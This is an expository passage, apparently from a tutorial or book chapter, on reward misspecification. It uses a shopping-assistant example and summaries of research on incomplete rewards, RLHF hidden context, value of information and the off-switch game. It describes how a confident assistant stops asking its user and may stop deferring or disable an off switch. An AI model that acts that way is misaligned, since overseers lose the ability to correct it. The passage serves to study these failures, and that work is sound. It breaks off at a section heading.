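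Now suppose the assistant may buy a washing machine for a laundry room that serves ten flats. It finds an industrial model that is very slow and louder than anything in the shop. Under "wants slow", a slower appliance has a reward 1 higher. The assistant counts this once for each flat, so it values the purchase at +10 compared with keeping the old machine. But the noise lowers Ana's reward by 5 for each flat, so the purchase's true value is −50.

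The fit in the shop puts no limit on this loss. If the noise cost 50 per flat, the purchase would be worth −500, and the divergence of "wants slow" would still be 0.006 nats. Writing the two quantities side by side shows why:

$$D(r) = \sum_x \mu(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_r(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad L(r) = \max_a r^*(a) - r^*(a_r)$$

Here *μ(x)* is how often Ana met situation *x* while the assistant watched, *r\** is her true reward, and *a_r* is the action that looks best under the reward *r*. The industrial machine counts toward the loss *L* but not the divergence *D*, because no pair in the shop contained it. A small divergence can guarantee a small loss only under a further assumption about how the assistant's later options relate to the ones Ana faced.

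Such an assumption is less safe when the assistant searches hard for high reward, because it will look for the slowest machine it can find, and very slow machines may be slow for reasons unrelated to quiet. The purchase could still turn out well if industrial machines happened to be well insulated, so the loss in this example comes from bad luck. The next question is when a loss is certain.

### Leaving out something the person values

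Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which optimizing an incomplete reward must eventually do harm. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. She gives a robot a reward that increases with some of these attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its reward until the reward approaches its highest feasible value.

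Their first theorem is that if the world settles, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on something that counts toward its reward. That would raise its reward, so the world would not yet have settled.

That need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem shows that it is a disaster when a large enough change to the world in any direction is either infeasible or undesirable. Under this condition, the robot pushes utility below any given level, however low, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. Without the condition, there is some incomplete reward and some path of optimization that keeps returning the person to an acceptable level of utility. The condition is met, for example, under a form of diminishing returns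 in which each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four values. The squares of these values can add up to at most 100. Setting each value to 5 gives a utility of 20. If the system's reward counts only revenue and engagement, the system does best by setting those two to about 7.1 and the others to zero, which gives a utility of 14.1. The loss is moderate because the square of a negative diversity value would still count toward the limit, leaving less for revenue and engagement. The loss can be unlimited only if some attribute keeps freeing resources as it gets worse.

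Ana's case differs from the model in that she gets nothing from slowness, so she wouldn't receive even the early gains that the recommender's designer gets before utility falls. The mechanism still applies if slowness and quiet compete for a resource. For example, if the assistant commissions machines on a fixed budget, it will spend nothing on soundproofing, because the money could buy more slowness. But a washing machine can only get so loud, which limits her loss. The theorem is most worrying for assistants with wide powers over things that can get much worse.

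Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how the person can keep the benefits. If the robot holds the ignored attributes constant, any increase in its reward also makes her better off. Otherwise, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources, she can give it a reward that covers the attributes she currently cares most about relative to the resources they take, and replace that reward before the world has changed much. If the robot might waste resources, she can guarantee only that she won't end up worse off, by switching it off at once. Either way, the robot has to let her switch it off or change its reward.

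### When the missing information is about the person

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons so that it can score a chatbot's answers. This model can have a similar gap. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who made them. If the right score for an answer depends on the reader, no reward based only on the answer can represent it.

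Their example is a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Its answers may mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the students have high incomes, and that an answer about the grant has a utility of 0 for them and an answer about something else has a utility of 1. For the other 20%, the grant answer has a utility of 20 and the other answer 0. If every student picks the answer that is better for them, the grant answer loses 80% of comparisons. The fitted reward then puts it 1.39 below the other answer, since a gap of 1.39 predicts an 80% preference at β = 1. This reward has zero divergence from the observed comparisons, yet the average utility is 4 for the grant answer and 0.8 for the other.

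Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result about the ranking that such a reward produces. Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons, draw the pairs uniformly at random, and let the reward give any score to each answer, with a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. The fitted reward then ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ is preferred to } b)$$

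Here 𝒜 is the set of possible answers. An answer's Borda count is therefore its average chance of winning a comparison.

This ranking can change when an unrelated answer is added to the data. Suppose 60% of students rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% to 40%, so it wins 60% of its comparisons on average. Answer B loses to A but beats C every time, so it wins 70% on average, and the fitted reward puts B first. If the developers never show C, the fitted reward puts A first, even though the students' preferences are the same. In the same way, the shop's catalogue determined whether the assistant settled on "wants slow" or "wants cheap".

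The problem arises partly because comparisons in this model show which answer a student prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a reward fitted by least squares to reported utilities would instead converge to the average utility, which would favour the grant answer. For comparison data, they propose fitting a distribution of scores to each answer. On data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, their method detected the conflict between the two criteria, so hidden context can be detectable even when a single score doesn't show it.

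The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the point to the objectives commonly used to train language models. Because these objectives aggregate preferences much as Borda count does, they can miss an answer that beats every other head to head. The survey also cites Dai and Fleisig (2024) for a limit to the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model's possible answers form a vast structured space, and the model changes while developers collect the data. The theorem therefore describes an idealized reward model. It establishes that the ranking can go wrong in this way, but only empirical work can show how often this happens in deployed models.

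### Treating a means as an end

A reward can also fit perfectly and lead to the worst possible outcome even when the true reward was available. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with a three-state environment. The first is an ordinary state with reward 0, the second is a stepping stone with reward −1, and the third is the goal, with a large reward *M*. An agent that tries to leave the ordinary state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the stepping stone, it can stay or move to the goal. After the goal, it returns to the ordinary state.

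Let *M* be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns 99 per cycle of about 102 steps, an average of 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the stepping stone forever earns −1 per step, and no policy does worse. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone +5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying earns 5 per step and moving on earns only 105 in about 102 steps, so the agent stays. Any learned reward above 0.99 for the stepping stone, about a hundredth of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

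People's choices can easily produce this error, because people judge a situation partly by what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues model someone who compares short pieces of behaviour by the reward received so far plus the value of the state reached, which is the reward expected from then on. The usual learning method assumes that the person considers only the reward received so far. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the person compares single steps, and the comparisons connect all the states, this method learns a reward equal to the value function up to a constant. The learned reward predicts the person's choices exactly, so its divergence is zero. In the three-state environment, an agent that maximizes it earns −1 per step for any ε, once *M* exceeds a modest threshold (about 1.01 when ε is 0.01).

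Marklund and colleagues point to a similar case in Atari experiments from 2018, in which an agent learned its reward from people. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent climbed to the top of a ladder, a step toward getting a key, and stayed there. They also imagine an automated therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to value each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion. Curing the patient would end these periods, so the therapist keeps producing short ones and never moves on to longer ones.

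The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of confusing reward with value is probably too strict for real settings. They expect the problem to arise when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. Many household tasks don't meet both conditions. For example, a robot rewarded for half-clearing tables can't keep collecting that reward, because it eventually runs out of tables.

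### How little behaviour may reveal about reward

In the three-state environment, the assumed model of choice was badly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a nearly correct model may not be enough. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. They assume that the true reward is in the hypothesis space, so any error comes from the model of how the person chooses.

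One theorem shows that in every model where predicted behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality, two rewards can produce arbitrarily similar behaviour while being almost as far apart as rewards can be. For example, at β = 1, someone whose reward favours tea over coffee by 0.01 picks tea 50.25% of the time. If her reward favoured coffee by 0.01, she would pick tea 49.75% of the time. These rewards are exact opposites, yet a tiny error in the model of the person can lead to inferring one when the other is true. The stakes can be high even when the preference looks weak, because a person with β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 10 produces the same percentages.

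Small errors in other assumptions can do as much damage. Suppose the model assumes that the person discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step. We can attach any number Φ to each state, and add 0.99 times the next state's number minus the current state's number to the reward, without changing the behaviour the model predicts. The additions cancel from one step to the next, so no observation can distinguish the two rewards. But if the person really discounts by 0.98, a remainder of 0.01 times the next state's number is left at each step. The numbers can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh everything she cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe, and prove the same for errors about how actions change the world.

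These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards makes a model fail Skalse and Abate's test, even if nearly all other pairs behave well. The experiments in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* were more encouraging, but Skalse and Abate object that the paper measures error by the numerical difference between two rewards. Scaling down a reward and its opposite makes that difference as small as one likes, even though the two still rank policies in opposite orders. The objection is sound in general, but it doesn't show that this problem occurred in the experiments.

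A designer could also remove the troublesome pairs by allowing fewer rewards. Skalse and Abate mention this option and note that the true reward must still be among those allowed. Their one reassuring result is that a wrong β still leads to a reward that ranks all policies correctly, if the rest of the model is right.

### Wrong beliefs about what the person could have done

Some experiments show ordinary losses as well as worst cases. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied robots that are wrong about a person's options. In their illustration, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper pack beside them. A robot that thinks she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. In all of these experiments, the robot's prior includes the true reward, and the error is in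 its model of the person.

The simulated person demonstrated a route across a 20 × 20 grid with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. She picked the best route available to her, but the robot assumed she was choosing from a different set of routes. Freedman and colleagues then compared the robot's later performance with that of a robot that knew her real options. They call the difference regret, and it can be negative if the robot's wrong assumption helps.

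| Routes the robot assumes she had | Best route overall | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly the same as her real ones | Available to her | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| All her real ones and more | Not available to her | 0.228 | 1.64 |
| Partly the same as her real ones | Not available to her | 2.059 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake usually didn't change what the robot did. A few very bad cases produced the high average in the last row. In those cases, the person had only bad routes and chose the least bad one, but it was the worst of the routes the robot believed she had. The robot inferred that she wanted long routes with plenty of lava, when she wanted the opposite.

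Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to treat a goal as the place to stop. This ruled out a route that avoided the lava entirely. The regret was 0.666, and the robot was less confident than one with the right model. Misspecification can therefore lead to bad actions without producing overconfidence after one demonstration.

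It is less clear whether a designer should overestimate or underestimate the person's options. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the person has many, since this makes the disastrous combination in the last row less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming few. In their example, someone guides a robot arm with a joystick and can't help spilling at least three quarters of a cup of coffee. A robot that thinks she could have kept the cup upright infers that she wants the coffee on the floor. They prove that, for a perfectly rational user, overestimating her options can make the robot completely certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating them at worst teaches it nothing. The advice differs partly because Freedman and colleagues average over random sets of routes, while Jonnavittula and Losey consider the worst case. For an assistant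 that can do serious damage, learning nothing is better than becoming certain of the wrong reward.

### A feature never seen and a feature never included

An assistant that meets something new can remain uncertain about it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer wrote a reward for crossing grass and dirt to reach a target. She forgot about lava, and her test map had none. The robot treats the reward she wrote as evidence of what she wants, and infers which true rewards would have made the written one a good choice on that map.

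Let *w* be the weights of a possible true reward and φ̃ the average features of the route that the written reward *w̃* produces on the test map. The updated belief is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

where *Z̃(w)* adds up the same exponential over all the rewards that the designer could have written. Every route on the map has zero lava, so the weight on lava drops out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The robot's belief about that weight stays exactly as wide as its prior, no matter how high β is. When lava later appears, a robot that plans for bad possibilities goes around it. A robot that simply maximizes expected reward may not, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such planning uses only the average of the belief and ignores its spread. The wide belief makes caution possible but doesn't produce it.

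In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor features, and lava produced unusual readings. The robot still avoided lava, because some of the possible rewards on those features would penalize it. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't expect their method to work well unless the prior includes at least a reasonable approximation to the true reward. They note that if the robot recorded only the colour of each square, as red, green and blue values, probably no reward in its space would represent the true one well.

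In the laundry room example, suppose the shopping assistant also records vibration, but no appliance in the shop vibrated. Its weight for vibration, per flat, then stays at its prior, say a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. If the industrial machine shakes all ten flats by one unit, the assistant still expects the purchase to be worth +10, but now with a standard deviation of 50. It sees a 42% chance that the purchase is a mistake, which is ample reason for caution, although the machine's noise contributes nothing to this doubt. If the machine is just as loud but doesn't vibrate, the only doubt left is the chance of about 1 in 8,100 that Ana wants cheap appliances.

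## Why a confident assistant stops asking

Asking Ana one question would stop the shopping assistant from buying the loud industrial washing machine, a purchase that would leave her 50 worse off. The assistant decides whether to ask by estimating what it would gain from her answer, and it bases that estimate on the same belief that leads it to buy the machine.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much more reward an agent expects, given its current beliefs, if it learns something before acting. To calculate it, the assistant first finds the expected reward of the action that looks best now. For each possible answer to its question, it then updates its beliefs as if it had heard that answer and finds the expected reward of the best action under the updated beliefs. It averages these expected rewards, weighted by how probable each answer seems now, and subtracts the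 first figure. If the same action would be best after every answer, the value is zero, however unsure the assistant is.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative when the information is free. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, states the theorem as

$$\sum_{E} p(E)\,\max_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(\cdot \mid E)}[f] \;\ge\; \max_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[f]$$

Here *p* is the agent's belief, *f* is an action it could take, and *E* is an answer it could get. To prove this, let *f*₀ be the action that looks best now. The agent can still choose *f*₀ after any answer, so the best action then is at least as good as *f*₀ on the updated belief. The updated expectations of *f*₀, averaged over the answers, equal its present expectation, which is the right-hand side.

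The theorem uses *p* to calculate the chances of the answers, the updates and the expected rewards. It holds whether or not *p* resembles the world, so it guarantees only that free information never looks harmful in advance. In Ana's case free information does harm. The machine is worth +10 under "wants slow". Suppose it is worth −10 under "wants cheap", because it is expensive. Before the assistant sees any choices, it gives each reward 50%, so it values the purchase at zero and has no reason to buy. After it watches fifty choices for free, it values the purchase at almost +10. It buys, and Ana loses 50.

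Neth questions the theorem on other grounds, because it requires the agent to maximize expected utility and to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will sometimes expect to do better by refusing information. These objections limit the theorem, but Ana's assistant stops asking even though it meets all the theorem's conditions.

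### Ninety-nine to one

Suppose the assistant finds the industrial machine after watching some of Ana's choices, and now gives "wants slow" a probability *p* of at least one half. It values buying the machine immediately at 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*). If it first asks Ana whether she wants the machine, it expects a yes under "wants slow" and a no under "wants cheap". It would then buy only when the purchase is worth +10, so it values asking at 10*p*, which is 10(1 − *p*) more than buying immediately. If answering truthfully takes Ana time worth 0.1, asking gains 10(1 − *p*) − 0.1, which is positive only while *p* is below 99%. The assistant therefore stops asking when the odds reach 99 to 1.

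The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. Each choice in the original shop adds 0.18 to the log odds on average, so the assistant typically reaches the stopping point after about 26 choices.

| Choices observed | Typical odds for "wants slow" | Expected gain from asking, before the cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 to 1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 37 to 1 | 0.27 |
| 26 | 108 to 1 | 0.09 |
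| 50 | 8,100 to 1 | 0.001 |

This calculation leaves out Ana's real loss of 50, because neither reward on the list assigns it. After fifty choices, the assistant estimates that her answer is worth about a thousandth of a unit, but it would actually save her 50.

In general, the assistant asks until the odds reach *S*/*c* − 1, where *S* is the loss it thinks it might cause and *c* is the loss from asking. Because the odds grow exponentially with the number of choices, cutting *c* to a tenth delays the stopping point by only about 13 choices. Raising the stakes tenfold has the same effect, but only if the assistant knows about them. An answer would always keep some value only if it were completely truthful and *c* were zero.

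The assistant stops asking sooner if it doubts Ana's answers. Suppose it assumes that she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Asking is then worth 10(0.95 − *p*) before subtracting its cost, and this value falls to zero when *p* reaches 95%. Above that, the assistant would treat a no as a mistake and buy anyway, so even a free question would be worthless. With the cost of 0.1, it stops asking at 94%, after about 15 choices.

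### Good questions on the wrong subject

If the assistant finds the machine early enough to ask, Ana says no and keeps her 50. But "wants cheap" is the only hypothesis that predicts a no, so an assistant that takes her answers as truthful becomes certain that she wants cheap appliances. The next machine it buys could be cheap and just as loud.

Many assistants also choose which questions to put, usually by expected information gain. For a question *Q* with possible answers *q*, this is the expected drop in the entropy *H* of the belief, a measure of how spread out the belief is:

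$$I(r; q \mid Q) = H(r) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(r \mid q)\big]$$

A question scores well if the hypotheses disagree about the answer. When Ana's assistant gives its two candidate rewards even odds, a choice between a slow, expensive appliance and a fast, cheap one scores 0.11 nats. A choice between a slow, cheap appliance and a fast, expensive one scores zero because both rewards predict the same answer. The comparison that would best show a person what Ana cares about is between a quiet appliance and a loud one with the same speed and price, where she would take the quiet one 95% of the time. It also scores zero, because the assistant records no difference between the two appliances and predicts a 50% chance of either answer under both rewards.

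Choosing questions this way also makes the assistant reach the wrong conclusion sooner. If it shows Ana only pairs of a slow, expensive appliance and a fast, cheap one, and the slower appliance is still the quieter one in 70% of pairs, the log odds for "wants slow" rise by 0.36 per choice instead of 0.18. The odds then pass 99 to 1 after about 13 questions instead of 26.

Better-chosen questions do help when the model includes the feature and people have only taught it badly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that carries a coffee cup or a kitchen utensil past people and obstacles. A person demonstrating the task may keep the cup away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The usual method starts from the belief learned from the demonstrations, including its errors, and wastes early questions correcting them.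 Merker and colleagues instead use a variance test to find the poorly taught features and a language model to identify irrelevant ones. They keep the learned weights for the well-taught features, treat all weights as equally likely for the poorly taught ones, and hold the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. In simulation, this beat the usual method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, telling people which features to attend to when they answered improved the results further.

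The method needs a list of candidate features, which Merker and colleagues assume the robot has. A feature missing from that list can't appear in the diagnosis, and one that the language model wrongly calls irrelevant is almost as likely to be missed. The explanations might make things worse for someone like Ana. If the robot told her to concentrate on price and she kept choosing by noise, it would interpret her choices as evidence about price.

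A more flexible reward function solves a different part of the problem. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, designed a system for assistive robots that learns how a robot's settings affect its user and which effects the user prefers. Its reward can be almost any smooth function of the measured outcomes, so the designers don't have to guess whether preferences are linear. With 30 simulated users, the system learned preferences from significantly fewer trials when it chose questions for their effect on later questions than when it chose them for immediate information gain. But the reward function still takes only measured outcomes as inputs, so it can reflect a user's embarrassment at how the device makes her walk only if that embarrassment shows up in one of them.

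### Question design when the model is wrong

Statisticians call the general method Bayesian optimal experimental design. An experimenter makes the observation with the highest expected information gain, updates the model, and repeats. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that the experimenter relies on the model both to choose the data and to interpret them.

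Informative data can mislead when the model is wrong. In one experiment, the truth is the curve *y* = 1 + 2*x* − 0.5*x*², plus noise, and the experimenter fits a straight line. Suppose *x* runs from 0 to 4. Measurements at the two ends determine a straight line most precisely, so the experimenter measures only there. The curve has a height of 1 at both ends, so the fitted line is flat at 1 and misses the hump in the middle, which rises to 3. Its squared error, averaged over the whole range, is six times that of a line fitted to evenly spread measurements. If the truth were a straight line, measuring at the ends would have been the better choice.

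Tang and colleagues divide the error into three parts. The first is the error of the best available hypothesis, which no choice of data can reduce. The second is the distance between that hypothesis and the one the learner has reached. The third depends on whether the first two add up or partly cancel. Their upper bound on the total error grows with the largest ratio between how often a situation comes up in use and how often it came up in training. That ratio is infinite for the industrial machine, so the bound puts no limit on the error in Ana's case.

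They tested remedies on the curve, on locating sources of sound, and on choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. On the curve, a rule that also favoured situations typical of later use beat both the standard method and random selection. Adding a preference for data likely to make the errors cancel gave the best results in all three tests. In the sound test, the standard method's error rose slightly even as its data became more representative, so unrepresentative data can't be the whole explanation. The remedy requires a description of the situations that will arise in use. If a shopping assistant's designers had foreseen the laundry room, the assistant might well have asked about it, but the designers would still have had to think of recording noise.

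Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, deal with faulty measurements. In their example, an experimenter chooses where to measure a signal to find two hidden objects. With clean data, the standard method measures close around both objects and finds them. When some readings are corrupted, the standard method explores badly and fails to find them. Their alternative gives less weight to readings that fit the model poorly, both when updating and when choosing where to measure next, and it finds both objects.

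This repair works well if the surprises are errors, as when the assistant is wrong only about how often Ana slips. But when the true reward is missing, the surprising choices may be the best evidence of it. If noise leads Ana to reject a machine that is both slow and cheap, an assistant that discounts surprises will give little weight to the clearest evidence that neither reward is right.

### Evidence that the assistant's own actions produce

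Once the assistant acts on its belief, it also determines which choices it sees next. Suppose it is now confident in "wants slow" and shows Ana only the slowest machines in the shop, which are all equally slow. She picks the quieter one, as before. Price is unrelated to noise among these machines, so her choices look like coin tosses to the assistant, which is what "wants slow" predicts when speeds are equal. The divergence of "wants slow" falls from 0.006 nats in the original shop to zero. "Wants cheap" predicts that she takes the cheaper machine 73% of the time, so its divergence is 0.12 nats. Each choice therefore raises the log odds of "wants slow" over "wants cheap" by 0.12 nats on average.

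This happens even in the shop where slow appliances are mostly loud, and where unrestricted pairs led the assistant to "wants cheap". If the assistant starts out convinced of "wants slow" and shows her only the slowest machines, it never sees her avoid slow ones. If it starts out convinced of "wants cheap" and shows her only the cheapest machines, her choices also confirm its belief, by 0.21 nats each. Two assistants could therefore serve the same woman in the same shop and each become more certain of a different wrong reward.

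Economists have a general account of such situations. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, consider agents who learn from the consequences of their own actions and whose models may all be wrong. For one agent without private information, they measure the fit of a hypothesis θ by

$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

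Here σ(*x*) is how often the agent takes action *x*, *Q* gives the real chances of its consequences, and *Q*_θ gives the chances that θ predicts. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a way of acting and a belief such that the actions are optimal given the belief, and the belief gives all its probability to hypotheses that minimize *K* for those actions. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, beliefs about consequences must be correct.

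An action the agent never takes has a weight of zero in *K*. As Esponda and Pouzo note, the formula therefore does not restrict beliefs about that action; only the hypothesis space does. The assistant that shows only slow machines is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and it can believe whatever "wants slow" implies about fast ones.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of their kind with finitely many actions and outcomes has such an equilibrium, and that if the agents' behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, narrow down the possible end points. Roughly, they show that the action an agent settles on must be optimal under every belief over the best-fitting hypotheses, while Esponda and Pouzo require it to be optimal under at least one.

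In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a teacher praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. The performances are independent, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one whatever the teacher does. The teacher's model leaves out this regression to the mean, so the teacher concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. The teacher then criticizes even some above-average performances, and never sees evidence that the criticism made no difference.

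In some equilibria, experimentation continues. In another example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Customers buy 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. But the monopolist's model assumes that the demand line is less steep than it really is. If she always charged 2, the best-fitting line would predict 10 sales at the high price, worth 100, and she would switch. If she always charged 10, every best-fitting line would predict sales at the low price worth between about 54 and 60, more than the 20 she was earning, and she would switch back. In the only equilibrium, she charges the high price one time in 36. Her best-fitting line then predicts 33.3 sales at the low price and 6.7 at the high one. Both predictions are wrong, and they make the two prices look equally profitable.

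### Beliefs that never settle

*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) works out when beliefs settle for an agent with two hypotheses that are both wrong. Each hypothesis has an action that would be best if that hypothesis were certain. If the first hypothesis's action produces data that the first hypothesis fits better than the second, the belief can converge to the first. If the second fits better, the data push the belief away from the first.

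The shops follow the same pattern. In the original shop, showing only slow machines supports "wants slow", and showing only cheap ones also supports "wants slow", by 0.06 nats per choice, so the assistant comes to believe "wants slow" whichever way it leaned at first. In a hypothetical second shop, the cheaper of two slow machines is quieter in 70% of pairs, and the slower of two cheap machines is quieter in 70% of pairs. Ana keeps taking the cheaper machine when the assistant leans toward "wants slow", and the slower one when it leans toward "wants cheap", so its belief keeps moving around even odds. The assistant therefore still has a reason to ask most of the time, but only about speed and price. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) also studies failures to converge caused by this feedback between belief, action and evidence.

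Patience can also affect whether a learner stops experimenting. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a seller who doesn't know how strongly her customers react to price and wrongly assumes that the reaction is equally strong at all prices. She can charge −1, 0 or 1 (the prices are rescaled) and considers two hypotheses. The best price is 1 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other, but each of these prices produces profits closer to what the other hypothesis predicts. Both predict the same profit at 0, so she learns nothing by charging it. If she discounts future profit at a rate above 6/σ², where σ is the noise in her profits, she ends up charging 0 forever. Below that rate, she always expects to gain more by experimenting, and she keeps alternating between −1 and 1.

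The patient seller does worse. Her true profit is −0.3 at the middle price and −1.3 at either of the others, so she gives up 1 in profit per unit of time to gather information that never leads her to a conclusion. A wrong model can therefore make an agent overvalue information as well as undervalue it. With a correct model, a patient enough agent would have found the best price.

Fudenberg and colleagues anticipate the objection that the seller would notice her beliefs cycling. They reply that every sequence of profits has positive probability under her model, so a strict Bayesian need not reject the model, and that their analysis also covers the time before a less strict Bayesian does.

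Their seller can see her own profits, which gives her an advantage over Ana's assistant. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one that it believes pays either a high or a low amount. If the true payoff is closer to the low amount, the agent eventually gives up the risky option for good. Suppose the assistant bought industrial machines for one building after another and could see Ana's reward of −50 each time. Since −50 is closer to −10 than to +10, it would stop buying them. But in an assistance game the assistant sees only Ana's actions, and it interprets them using the two rewards on its list.

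## Why a confident assistant stops deferring

An assistant that no longer asks Ana anything may still let her stop it. Asking gives the assistant information for its own decision, while deferring lets Ana approve or veto the action. The best-known theorem about deference implies that confidence alone doesn't end it, even if her true reward is missing from the assistant's list of possible rewards. Other conditions must also hold, but they are common.

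### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the question to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. She knows *U*, while the robot has only a belief about it. Both receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game. The robot has three options:

- It can act immediately, which is worth *U*. Disabling the off switch first counts as acting immediately.
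- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth *U*, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational person lets the robot go ahead if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative, so proposing and waiting is worth *U* or 0, whichever is larger. The theorem is that waiting is never worse than the other two options, provided the wait itself doesn't reduce utility. It is strictly better than both if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

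The proof is short. Whatever *U* is, the larger of *U* and 0 is at least *U* and at least 0. Its expected value is therefore at least as high as that of acting and at least as high as that of switching off. Compared with acting, waiting gains what the person saves by vetoing bad actions. Compared with switching off, it gains the good actions that she lets through. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the smaller of these two gains:

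$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\} = \min\big\{P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0],\;\; P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\big\}$$

Both gains are positive if the action might be good and might be bad, which proves the second part.

The result depends on the link between the veto and *U*. If lightning sometimes tripped the switch, regardless of what the robot was about to do, waiting would be worth some fraction of *U*. That is never more than the better of *U* and 0, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to the switch. But when a rational person controls the switch, the robot learns the sign of *U* from whether that person vetoes the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never looks harmful in advance.

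### Sure of the goal and still waiting

In this game, the assistant keeps deferring as it becomes more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the reasoning holds even for a robot that is highly confident that the action is good.

After fifty choices in the shop, the assistant expects to gain only about 0.001 by waiting for Ana's verdict on the industrial washing machine. That was too little to justify asking her a question, but it is enough to justify waiting if waiting is free. So the assistant proposes the purchase, Ana vetoes it, and she avoids the loss of 50.

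Ana's veto stops the purchase even though neither reward on the assistant's list is right. The assistant only needs to believe that her veto is reliable and to have one reward on its list under which the purchase is bad, for whatever reason. It will misread the veto as a sign that she wants cheap appliances.

The incentive to wait shrinks quickly as the assistant becomes more certain. Suppose its belief about the value of a purchase is a normal distribution with a mean of +10. If the standard deviation is 50, as it was for the machine that vibrates, waiting gains about 15. If it is 5, waiting gains 0.04, and if it is 2, about a ten-millionth. The gain never disappears, because a normal distribution always leaves some probability below zero, but a very small drawback or doubt can outweigh a ten-millionth.

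Confidence alone is not enough to make the assistant stop deferring. Another condition must also hold: the action may not be bad under any reward on its list, waiting may have a downside, or the assistant may think that the person makes mistakes.

### When every reward on the list approves

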